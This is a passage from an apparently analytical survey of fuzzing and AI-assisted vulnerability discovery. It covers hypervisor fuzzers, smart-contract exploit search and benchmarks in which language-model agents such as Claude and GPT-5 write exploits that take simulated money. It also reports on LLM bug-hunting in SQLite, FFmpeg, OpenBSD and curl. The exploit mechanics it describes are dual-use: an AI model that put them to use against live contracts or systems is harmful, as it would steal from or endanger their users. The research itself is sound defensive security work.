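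From that side there is no file to damage. A guest that wants to send a network packet writes to an address that belongs to a simulated network card. The processor then pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, which does whatever a real card would have done and resumes the guest. Bulekov, Liu and colleagues, in *HYPERPILL*, divide the possible inputs into three kinds:

- The guest can read and write a device's registers, through numbered ports or special memory addresses.
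- It can make a hypercall, a direct request to the hypervisor, whose format differs from one hypervisor to another.
- It can leave data in its own memory and tell a device where to find it. The hypervisor then reads the data whenever it likes.

All three are awkward to fuzz. Most port numbers and addresses have no device behind them, so most random values are wasted. Data in shared memory is useful only if it is in the right place and format when the hypervisor reads it. The hypervisor also keeps state between inputs, so if one input switches off a simulated device, later inputs to that device have no effect.

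An early tool, VDF, avoided part of the problem by taking individual simulated devices out of QEMU, a widely used hardware emulator, and fuzzing them with AFL. Its successor, Hyper-Cube, is much cruder. *V-Shuttle*, a paper on another hypervisor fuzzer, describes it as a custom operating system that runs as the guest and writes random values to the device interfaces, without coverage feedback. Yet Schumilo and colleagues report that Hyper-Cube beat VDF on nearly every benchmark, because VDF was so slow that its feedback could not make up for trying fewer inputs. Böhme and Paul calculated this trade-off.

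Nyx, from 2021, makes feedback fast enough to be useful. It runs the hypervisor under test inside a second hypervisor, which can restore the entire virtual machine to a saved state thousands of times a second, so each input starts from the same conditions. Nyx measures coverage with a feature of Intel processors that records which code has run, so it doesn't need the source code. On simple devices, Nyx typically needed a few minutes more than Hyper-Cube to reach the same coverage. On complex ones it did significantly better, partly because Schumilo and colleagues wrote detailed specifications for some of them.

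HyperPill needs no such specifications, because every hypervisor for a given type of processor has to set up its virtual machines through the same hardware interface. HyperPill saves the complete state of a running hypervisor, loads it into a simulated processor and reads the hardware tables to find which memory belongs to the guest. It then tries each port and candidate address to see which ones make the hypervisor run device code. During fuzzing, whenever the hypervisor reads the guest's memory, HyperPill supplies bytes from the current input, so the data is always where the hypervisor looks for it. For hypercalls, it fills the processor's registers with random values and watches for those values in comparisons, much like AFL++'s CmpLog.

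HyperPill is slow because it simulates the processor. It averaged about 33 runs a second on QEMU's devices, compared with about 200 for ViDeZZo, a fuzzer that works from the source code. But HyperPill wastes fewer of its runs, and it covered more code than ViDeZZo and a third fuzzer, Morphuzz, on 10 of 12 devices.

### Crashes, memory errors and escapes

The least serious hypervisor flaws let a guest crash the hypervisor or use up its resources, which may interrupt other customers' machines but doesn't expose their data. A memory error is more serious because an attacker might be able to use it to take control of the hypervisor. An escape has been demonstrated only when someone has shown code from the guest taking effect outside the guest.

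HyperPill found 26 new bugs in runs of 24 hours. Sorted by the descriptions that Bulekov and colleagues give, they are:

| Hypervisor | Crash or denial of service | Memory error | Kind not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| macOS Virtualization Framework | 0 | 6 | 0 |

None of the 26 is listed as a demonstrated escape. Some of the memory errors might allow one, but QEMU's device code usually runs as an ordinary program on the host, so an attacker who took it over would still face the host kernel's restrictions. Nyx found 44 new bugs in total. Schumilo and colleagues requested 22 entries for them in the CVE catalogue, which does not require a working exploit.

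Even without escapes, the results support the prevalence claim for software whose whole purpose is isolation. OSS-Fuzz had tested QEMU with Morphuzz since 2020, and HyperPill still found 11 bugs in it. One was an overflow in a simulated storage device that had been under test all that time. HyperPill reached it by supplying only the 278 bytes of guest memory that QEMU read. The older tools would have filled several thousand bytes and made most of their changes to ones that had no effect. As with Csmith and EMI, the earlier fuzzer had reached its limits while bugs remained.

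A whole interface can also go untested. Some cloud customers run a hypervisor of their own inside a virtual machine, which is called nested virtualization and requires extra code in the outer hypervisor. *NecoFuzz* (2025) lists seven vulnerabilities in such code, with CVE numbers from 2017 to 2022, and states that no earlier fuzzing study had explicitly addressed it. (Nyx itself depends on KVM's nested virtualization to run its tests.)

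### Smaller interfaces, safer languages and a verified kernel

Engineers have responded by giving untrusted code less to attack. gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between a container and Linux. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel, so the container usually can't reach flaws in rarely used parts of Linux. Firecracker, from Amazon, offers virtual machines only a handful of simulated devices. Removing code removes all its flaws, including those triggered too rarely for fuzzing to find. But the remaining code still has to be correct. gVisor has to reproduce much of Linux's behaviour, and syzbot's dashboard lists it as a separate target.

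gVisor and Firecracker also use languages that prevent most memory errors, Go and Rust respectively. Bulekov and colleagues mention Firecracker's choice as a response to how critical device code is. At least 15 of the 26 bugs HyperPill found were memory errors, which such languages are meant to prevent. These languages often halt the program when a check fails, which turns a possible escape into a crash. The protection is incomplete because Rust lets programmers switch off some checks in marked sections, and Firecracker relies on KVM, which is written in C. In 2026 a language model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language.

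The strongest counterargument to this evidence is seL4, a kernel with a machine-checked proof, completed in 2009, that its C code does only what its specification allows. Further proofs, for certain processors and configurations, show that the specification isolates programs from each other and that the compiled machine code matches the C. Within the scope of the proof, there are no memory errors for a fuzzer to find. The proof was feasible partly because seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside seL4 as separate programs, and the proof doesn't cover them.

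Like CompCert's proof, seL4's depends on assumptions. The hardware must behave as modeled. The boot code, some short pieces of assembly language, and the handling of the processor's caches must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trusted or blocked. Whoever builds the system must also give each program only the access it should have, because seL4 will enforce even a bad configuration. The proof of isolation doesn't rule out timing leaks, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

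An operator can run Linux as a guest on seL4, so that a flaw in the guest stays inside its virtual machine as long as the assumptions behind seL4's proof hold. The operator loses some convenience and hardware support, and everything inside the guest still shares one unverified kernel. No comparable proof exists for the whole of Linux, KVM or Hyper-V, which most cloud machines use.

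## Smart contracts, where a flaw pays whoever finds it

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money, and it pays out according to its code, without a person approving each payment. Users call its functions by sending transactions, and nobody can reverse the result. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for such programs, and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) runs the same kind. People use contracts to build exchanges, lenders and other services, known as decentralized finance, or DeFi. A mistake in the code may let a stranger take everything the contract holds.

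Smart contracts are better suited to automated search than most software. Their code and stored data are public, so a searcher can copy a blockchain's state at a given moment and test transactions on the copy, which responds as the original would have. The searcher can also use profit as a test oracle. If a series of transactions leaves a stranger richer at the contract's expense, the contract probably has a flaw, even if nothing crashed. Some profits are legitimate, such as from buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another, so a person may still have to check where the money came from.

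### How contract fuzzers work

A contract keeps its data between transactions, so a single input is often not enough to test it. In an auction, for example, a fuzzer has to place bids before it can test how the contract pays out.

The fuzzer Echidna needs an invariant, a condition that should hold whatever users do. For a token, the invariant could be that no account holds more than the total supply. *Vulnerabilities of smart contracts and mitigation schemes* (2024) explains that the tester writes the condition as a small function that returns true while it holds. Echidna then sends the contract many transactions and, if the function returns false, prints the steps that led there. According to *Wake 5* (2026), a paper on another testing tool, Echidna keeps inputs that reach new code, as AFL does, and collects constants from the compiled contract to use as values. *EF/CF* (2023) describes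 a faster fuzzer that accepts the same invariants and checks them after every transaction. An invariant can catch faulty logic that no sanitizer would, but only if someone thinks to write it.

*Harvey* (Wüstholz and Christakis, 2019) describes a fuzzer that predicts which new inputs are likely to reach new code and generates whole sequences of transactions. On 27 real contracts, these two techniques mostly made it orders of magnitude faster at covering code and detecting vulnerabilities. In *Targeted Greybox Fuzzing with Static Lookahead Analysis* (2019), a version of Harvey that also analyses the code ahead did significantly better on 83% of the hard-to-reach locations, with median speed-ups of up to 14 times. Both trials were small and mainly compared Harvey with other versions of itself.

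*ItyFuzz* (Shou, Tan and Sen, 2023) tries to avoid repeating old transactions. Its example is a contract with a counter that starts at 0, a function that adds 1 to it, and a bug that appears only when the counter reaches a certain number, such as 10. A fuzzer that stores sequences of transactions starts from a fresh contract every time. To try one new transaction with the counter at 9, it must first repeat nine old ones, so 90% of its work at that stage is repetition. Smartian, an earlier fuzzer, spent more than 90% of its time on repeats when Shou and colleagues ran it on this contract.

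ItyFuzz instead saves copies of the contract's data and can start from any of them directly. It has to be selective about which states it saves, because a test version that saved half of all states at random ran out of memory after about three seconds on most contracts. ItyFuzz favours states that bring some comparison in the code closer to being true. If the code checks for a higher number, for example, it prefers a counter at 8 to a counter at 7. This is the same branch distance measure, applied to saved states instead of tests.

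Shou and colleagues tried ItyFuzz on 42 projects that attackers had already exploited. Reputable firms had audited most of them. With an hour for each project, ItyFuzz produced working exploits for 36, in 13.8 seconds on average. It missed the others mainly because some exploits needed a particular address or digital signature that the fuzzer had no hint of. An address has 160 bits, so guessing one would take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ tries on average.

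Each of those 42 projects had a flaw worth exploiting, but most contracts presumably don't. ItyFuzz also scanned 45,000 projects on Ethereum and BSC for five minutes each and found exploits in 21 of them, about one in 2,100. An attacker could have used these exploits to steal over $500,000 in total. ItyFuzz has no model of what any contract is for, so its finds are successes for blind search, and some of them were flaws in a contract's logic.

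A fuzzer's starting state can matter more than how long it runs. In August 2022 attackers took $190 million from Nomad, a service for moving money between blockchains, 41 days after its developers released a faulty contract. The developers' script set the contract up correctly in tests, but the live contract had the wrong starting values. The fuzzer ItyFuzz found nothing when it started from the script, but it found the flaw in 0.3 seconds when it started from a copy of the live blockchain. Shou and colleagues already knew where to look, so the 0.3 seconds doesn't include the time needed to pick Nomad from thousands of other projects.

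### Bots that copy profitable transactions

Most transactions are publicly visible for a few seconds before they enter the ledger. During that time, a bot can copy a pending transaction, replace the sender's address with its own and test the copy in a simulation. If the copy makes money, the bot sends it with a higher fee so that it runs before the original. The bot doesn't need to analyse why the transaction is profitable. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021), a study of such cases on Ethereum, notes that the bots use no advanced techniques and that example code is easy to find.

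Traders responded by routing their transactions through private contracts that accept commands only from their owner. Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) built a tool called APE to test how well this protects traders, and described it in *The Blockchain Imitation Game*. APE copies the private contracts too, and alters the copies so that the copier controls them and gets paid. It tracks how data moves through the code, as white-box tools do, but has no model of the trade's purpose. Qin and colleagues ran it on every transaction from August 2021 to July 2022.

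| | Ethereum | BSC |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions examined | 431 million | 2.37 billion |
| Copied by changing the address | 43,979 | 516,128 |
| Simulated profit | $13.9 million | $13.3 million |
| Copied only by altering contracts | 26,127 | 52,799 |
| Simulated profit | $135.1 million | $29.5 million |

The total is $149 million on Ethereum and $42.7 million on BSC. About one Ethereum transaction in 6,200 was worth copying. APE took 0.07 seconds on average to prepare a copy, while Ethereum added a new block of transactions about every 13 seconds.

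These totals estimate what a copier who assembled the blocks could have earned, not what real bots earned. Such a copier sees every pending transaction and decides the order. Ordinary bots see fewer, because some people send valuable transactions privately. The totals also assume that nobody would have changed their behaviour during a year of such copying.

About half of the Ethereum total came from just 29 transactions, which belonged to 13 known attacks on DeFi projects. In those cases APE would have taken the money before the attackers did, or before well-meaning hackers who took it in order to return it. Somebody else had already found the flaw, and Qin and colleagues state that APE cannot invent an attack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a program can exploit a flaw without understanding it, but most of the profit doesn't show that a program can find one.

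APE also exposed five vulnerabilities that nobody had disclosed. The largest was in a contract that received $28.6 million in deposits during the year and forwarded them to whatever recipient the caller named. When someone used this contract normally, APE replaced the recipient with its own contract and made a profit. The user's transaction worked like a seed because it already had the right structure, and the profit check revealed the mistake. Qin and colleagues then inspected the case by hand and recognized it as a vulnerability.

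### What thefts reveal about search

The blockchain is a kind of natural experiment because anyone can search contracts for flaws, finding one can bring a reward, and a successful theft leaves a public record. But the record doesn't show how the thief found the flaw, or how many people searched and found nothing. Contracts that hold more money also tend to get more audits, so the effect of the reward is hard to separate from the effect of the audits.

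Monthly losses are even less informative. CryptoSlate's *How 11 audits couldn’t stop Balancer’s $128 million hack redefining DeFi risks* reports that the security company PeckShield counted $18 million in losses from hacks in October 2025, the lowest monthly total of that year. In November a single theft pushed the total past $120 million. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025) reports a far larger theft, of about $1.5 billion, from a wallet at the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But the thieves had tricked the people who controlled the wallet into approving a malicious change, so the loss didn't depend on a programming error that a fuzzer could have found.

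### Four years of a rounding error at Balancer

The November theft was from Balancer, an exchange whose contracts hold pools of tokens for users to trade against. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer put the amount stolen at $121.1 million and said that emergency measures had protected or recovered $45.7 million. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, date the flaw to July 2021, so it had been in public code for more than four years.

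The cause was rounding. In some trades, the code multiplied the amount a trader wanted by an exchange rate and rounded the result down, so it charged the trader slightly too little. The error is always less than one of the token's smallest units. At a rate of 1.058, that makes no practical difference to a trader who wants 17 million units, but for one who wants 17 units, the exact result is 17.99 and the code uses 17, an error of about 5.5%. Pools rarely have such small balances in normal use, but an attacker could create them deliberately.

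Four firms had audited parts of Balancer, and at least three have described what they covered:

- OpenZeppelin carried out two audits in 2021. The pools it examined didn't use exchange rates in this calculation, so the rounding was harmless there. A comment in the code even warned that this would change if someone altered the scaling. The developers added the type of pool that suffered most of the attacks ten days after the second audit ended.
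- Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes several reviews by the company that makes Echidna. In early 2021 the fuzzer found similar rounding errors. In October 2021 the auditors reported the same vulnerability in another type of pool, but they couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it and marked it as being of "undetermined severity". When they reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, in 2022, the mathematical library with the flaw was outside the agreed scope.
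- Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains what that firm proved in 2022. Users' shares in a pool could never add up to more than the recorded total, and nobody could create new shares without adding assets. Neither property limits how much a single trade can gain from rounding.

With hindsight, Certora names two other properties that would have caught the flaw. One is that a user who swaps one token for another and then swaps back must never end up with more than before. This is short enough to write as an invariant for a fuzzer. So better search alone would not have been enough, because the tests and proofs lacked the right oracle. (These accounts come from firms with reputations to protect, but they agree on the cause and are fairly open about what the firms missed.)

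The auditors also had a warning whose importance they couldn't judge. Trail of Bits points out that a loss of one unit may not seem significant when a fuzzer first reports it. A working exploit would have shown that the loss mattered. But a blind search for profit might also have struggled to find one, because an attack becomes profitable only once a pool is nearly empty and the gain exceeds the costs. Until then, most attempts look equally worthless, which is known as the flag problem.

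None of the three firms explains how the attackers found the flaw. According to Trail of Bits, few people in 2021 thought rounding errors could be used for large thefts. That changed after such errors caused the losses at Hundred Finance in 2023 and Sonne Finance in 2024. Balancer's attackers probably looked for this kind of mistake because others had already profited from it, in which case their search was not blind.

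### Agents that read the code

Language-model agents now also search for these flaws. They read the source code and can work out what a function is supposed to do, so their search is not blind, even when they use the same profit oracle as a fuzzer. An early example is A1, by Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou, who also worked on the imitation study. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a language model writes exploits with specialized tools, and A1 runs them on real blockchain states to check whether they make a profit.

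Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in a project with Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent gets the source code, a local copy of the blockchain from the relevant time, and an hour to write an exploit. The attempt succeeds if the agent's balance rises by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency, a threshold meant to exclude tiny trading profits.

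Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of the models may have read about the real thefts from these contracts in training, so Xiao and colleagues also looked at contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 on which the researchers could test it fairly.

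They report that the money the best models could take doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. This trend is fragile because two of the 19 flaws account for 92% of the money, so the total depends mostly on whether a model exploits those two and how thoroughly. GPT-5 took $1.12 million using one of them, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by going after every pool that shared the flaw.

All of those contracts were known to be vulnerable. To see whether agents could find new flaws at a profit, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent BSC contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Both agents found the same number of new flaws, two, and the exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation. For GPT-5 the costs were:

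| | Amount |
|---|---|
| One attempt on one contract | $1.22 |
| All 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
| Per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average value of a flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

With only two flaws found, the profit depended largely on chance. One exploit was worth about $2,500, and without it GPT-5 would have lost more than $2,000. Better filtering of contracts and cheaper models should reduce the cost, and the models used are already about a year old. The two flaws amount to about one per 1,400 contracts, while ItyFuzz found exploits in about one project in 2,100. The samples are too different to rank the methods, but both scans found nothing in the great majority of contracts.

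OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark, made with the investment firm Paradigm, that tests finding, fixing and exploiting flaws separately. It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best scores at launch were 45.6% for detection and 41.5% for repair.

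OpenAI says agents do best at exploitation because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the money is gone. In the detection task, they sometimes stop after finding one flaw. Most of the benchmark's flaws come from audit competitions, and widely used contracts may be harder to attack. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits, found at least four flaws that the benchmark labels as severe but that nobody could exploit in practice.

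Newer work combines the methods. *Wake 5* lists systems in which a language model writes the invariants and a fuzzer or prover checks them, which could reduce the dependence on human foresight that hurt Balancer. In one of its own experiments, an agent wrote a program that calculated promising inputs with a constraint solver, and the fuzzer only had to run them. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a team of three agents that build attacks to show whether a suspected flaw is exploitable, a question Balancer's auditors left open.

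### Money as an incentive and as an oracle

The prospect of money brings in more searchers and keeps them searching. Entry is cheap, since over 99% of APE's successful copies on Ethereum would have needed less than 5 ether, Ethereum's currency, in starting funds. Agents in the SCONE-bench project found two new flaws, and other searchers found both as well. Four days after the agents found one, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous hacker independently found the other and returned the money at risk to its owners.

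In terms of the earlier calculations, an incentive raises the number of tries, n, but not the chance that one try succeeds, p. Balancer's flaw yielded over $100 million, yet nobody exploited it for years, presumably because hardly anyone was trying the right kind of transaction. The incentive also fades when the expected reward falls below the cost of searching. At GPT-5's success rate, an attacker would lose money searching contracts whose flaws were worth less than $1,738 on average.

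The oracle works whether or not anyone wants the money. Shou and colleagues didn't steal from the projects they tested, but their fuzzer could automatically recognize a successful theft without a person writing an invariant for each contract, which made it possible to scan 45,000 projects. Whether an automated search gets a comparable signal of success also matters in the AI case.

A profit oracle, however, misses flaws that harm users without enriching anyone, such as a mistake that locks money in a contract forever. Fuzzers have trouble detecting locked money anyway. *EF/CF* explains that a fuzzer would have to show that no sequence of transactions can ever release the money, and running more transactions can't prove that.

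## What language models found in code that had been fuzzed for years

Language models now search large amounts of code that fuzzers have already tested, which can reveal flaws the fuzzers missed. Like the smart-contract agents, they read the source code, so their search is not blind. If they find a flaw that years of fuzzing missed, finding it may require understanding the code, or the fuzzers may only have lacked a suitable harness, seed or oracle.

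### Big Sleep and SQLite

In 2024 Google Project Zero described a flaw that its agent Big Sleep had found in the database engine SQLite. The researchers gave the agent, which ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems.

The agent suspected that the changed code mishandled conditions in certain queries. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. It then looked through the source code for a built-in substitute and chose generate_series, which produces a list of numbers. A query on it crashed, in a slightly different way from what the agent had suspected. Only after the crash did the agent explain the fault precisely and write a short query to trigger it:

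```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite refers to columns by number and uses −1 for a row's own identifier. One function didn't account for the −1 and used it to calculate a position in an array, so it wrote to memory before the start of the array. Although SQLite had been fuzzed for years, this flaw was recent. The developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

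OSS-Fuzz could not have found the flaw, because its harness left out generate_series. Another harness contained an older copy of the function, without the flaw. The researchers checked that the seeds contained both "generate_series" and "rowid", then ran AFL on the same program the agent had used. AFL found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to its dictionary didn't help much. AFL seemed to find the flaw quickly only from a seed very close to the crashing query, because coverage gave it little guidance.

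The team admits that AFL is a poor tool for SQL, since most random changes to a query make it invalid. A generator that builds valid queries and fills in table and column names at random would probably have soon produced a query like this one. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The experiment is therefore good evidence against AFL with these seeds but much weaker evidence against blind search in general.

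### Two old flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it initially released only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of the model's ability to find flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To keep it from finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they started each run on a different file, beginning with those the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw.

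One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on. The flaw dates from 2003 and became exploitable when developers reorganized the code in 2010. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The value 65,535 marks a position that belongs to no slice. But nothing limits the number of slices, so in a frame with 65,536 of them, the last is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats positions that belong to no slice as part of that one and writes outside the permitted memory.

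Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, and coverage gives a fuzzer little reason to add more. AFL's coarse counts, for example, would give it almost no feedback on the way from 128 slices to 65,536. The file would also have to be large. At ten bytes per slice, the frame alone would take about 655 kilobytes, while the harnesses that missed the NSS flaw stopped at 10,000 bytes. Someone who notices that the table and the slice counter have different limits can work out the required number directly. (Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because it would be hard to exploit.)

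The other flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let a stranger crash a machine over the internet. When part of a transmission goes missing, the receiving computer can report which later bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not its start. A report could crash the machine if its start was both at or before the only gap and after the highest byte reported so far. This should have been impossible, but OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting them as 32-bit numbers and checking the sign of the result, and both comparisons gave the wrong answer when the start was about 2.1 billion bytes away from the real data.

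Random packets would almost never trigger this, since the fuzzer would need an open connection with exactly one gap. But a programmer could write a harness that sets up such a connection and then varies only the start of the range. The number of start values that pass both comparisons is at most the number of bytes between the gap and the highest reported byte. If that distance is 1,000 bytes, at most about one value in 4.3 million works. At 100 tries a second, a blind search would take at least about 12 hours on average, with the crash serving as the oracle.

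The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Like fuzzing, a search by a language model is therefore a long series of tries, but each try costs dollars instead of a tiny fraction of a cent and is far more likely to succeed.

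### Seven thousand entry points

These two flaws are selected successes. A more systematic test used about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, with one run for each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over which code the program executes next.

| Model | Levels 1–2 | Levels 3–4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
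| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250–275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced a crash at about one entry point in twelve. The entry points are probably the harnesses that OSS-Fuzz itself uses. If so, OSS-Fuzz could have sent the same inputs, and a missing harness would not explain why these flaws had survived. But OSS-Fuzz may have already reported some of the milder crashes, which developers then left unfixed. The ten crashes at level 5 are better evidence of flaws that fuzzing missed, because those targets were fully patched.

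### Reports, reviews and patches

The public totals have grown since then. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for November 2, covering all its models and not only Mythos Preview:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers after review | 1,862 |
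| Reported without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Developers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported across 680 projects. The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs somebody had already reported and bugs developers are unlikely to fix.

The severity of the flaws is less certain. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical.

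Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the data "fishy" because developers had patched almost none of the findings and Anthropic would not release details. Part of the delay in patching comes from checking the findings. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, another FFmpeg flaw entered Anthropic's tracker on March 26, reached FFmpeg's developers on May 28, and had a patch by June 5. Anthropic's May update put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but like the syzbot figures, this average presumably leaves out unfixed bugs.

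Fixes by a project's own developers are better evidence than a count of candidates. According to the same update, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

### Five findings in curl

Mythos produced less impressive results on curl, a file-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a report on about 178,000 lines of curl's code, which somebody with access to the model had produced for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team concluded that three were false alarms about behaviour the documentation already describes, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any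 false alarms, and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, but curl was an unusually hard target by then. In the preceding eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. Fuzzers had tested curl for years before those tools arrived, so the fixes are good evidence that fuzzing had missed a lot, and the one remaining vulnerability is only weak evidence against that. Stenberg considers AI tools much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers. He says they can detect when code contradicts its own comments or a protocol's specification, neither of which a fuzzer checks.

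He also expects further scans to find more. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a language-model tool, AFuzz, that found new bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in the same environment where Big Sleep had already found some. Searches that use understanding also miss flaws, so the number they find is a lower limit on how many the fuzzers missed.

### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. He works for AISLE, whose system found the twelve OpenSSL flaws announced in January 2026. He gave eight models, most of them small, the faulty function from another flaw that Mythos Preview had found, a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD. FreeBSD's file server copied up to 400 bytes from a stranger's message into a space with room for 96. All eight models noticed the overflow,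 but only one worked out the whole chain of errors in the OpenBSD flaw.

But Fort had already picked out the right function for the models, and a model's report of a flaw is less useful if it also reports flaws in safe code. When he gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, three of them called it vulnerable every time, and only one was right every time. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a harder test, in which researchers gave models the whole file and tools to examine it, and none of the models found either flaw.

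AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a later version of its approach, using models as small as Fort's, found the FreeBSD flaw in a whole codebase without anyone selecting the function. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that when an outsider tried this on about 50 files with two freely available models, both at first seemed to miss the flaw. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes replicating this kind of finding with commercial models and an open-source workflow.

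Most of these testers knew that a flaw existed and roughly where it was, as in Boeck's experiment on Heartbleed. The fixes in curl are better evidence that several tools can find unknown flaws.

Finding the FreeBSD flaw probably didn't require understanding. An ordinary sanitizer can detect such an overflow. The main obstacle for a fuzzer is that the server ignores messages without a valid 16-byte handle, but a tester who controls the server could have the harness supply one.

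### Fuzzers and models together

Most of the new tools combine fuzzing with language models. A model can write the fuzzing harness, as one did for the OpenSSL flaw from 2024. *SAFuzz* (2026) uses an agent to write harnesses for code that language models have generated. Oracles built for fuzzing can also check the bugs that a model reports. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs that an earlier model found in Firefox were real, which they credit to AddressSanitizer. They have no equally reliable check for faulty logic.

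The largest comparison comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source projects in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old ones. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, or 25 according to a later study. Team Atlanta won, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models.

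That later study, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws. The fuzzer had 16 processor cores, up to six hours and three attempts, and ran only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by the fuzzer | Found only by the entrants | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
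| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

The fuzzer found over half the flaws, but the organizers had deliberately made some of them easy to find to test patching. It did badly in Java partly because the inputs had to follow stricter formats and the seeds were worse.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 22 additional flaws found mainly to language models. Triggering some of these flaws required a valid PDF or spreadsheet with a particular structure inside it, and triggering others required data that would be dangerous only after decompression. In 15 of the 22 cases, the systems also had information about which recent change to examine. Two flaws that nobody found involved encryption or similar calculations, where the models kept making mistakes.

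The entrants' systems mixed many techniques, so it is hard to credit any one technique with a particular find. The team that placed second in total points for finding flaws relied on traditional fuzzing and program analysis, and used models only for supporting tasks such as writing seeds. Theori scored highest for finding flaws in Java, and its leader told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that the system would still work without its non-AI parts. Reliability also affected the scores, because several systems stopped working before the end. Zhang and colleagues, whose study was led from the winning team's university, think a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

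One of the competing teams has since built *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), in which models flag suspicious code and a coverage-guided fuzzer helps test it. It found 36 of 40 flaws from the final and 41 new ones in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects. Developers have confirmed 26 of the new flaws.

### How much needed understanding

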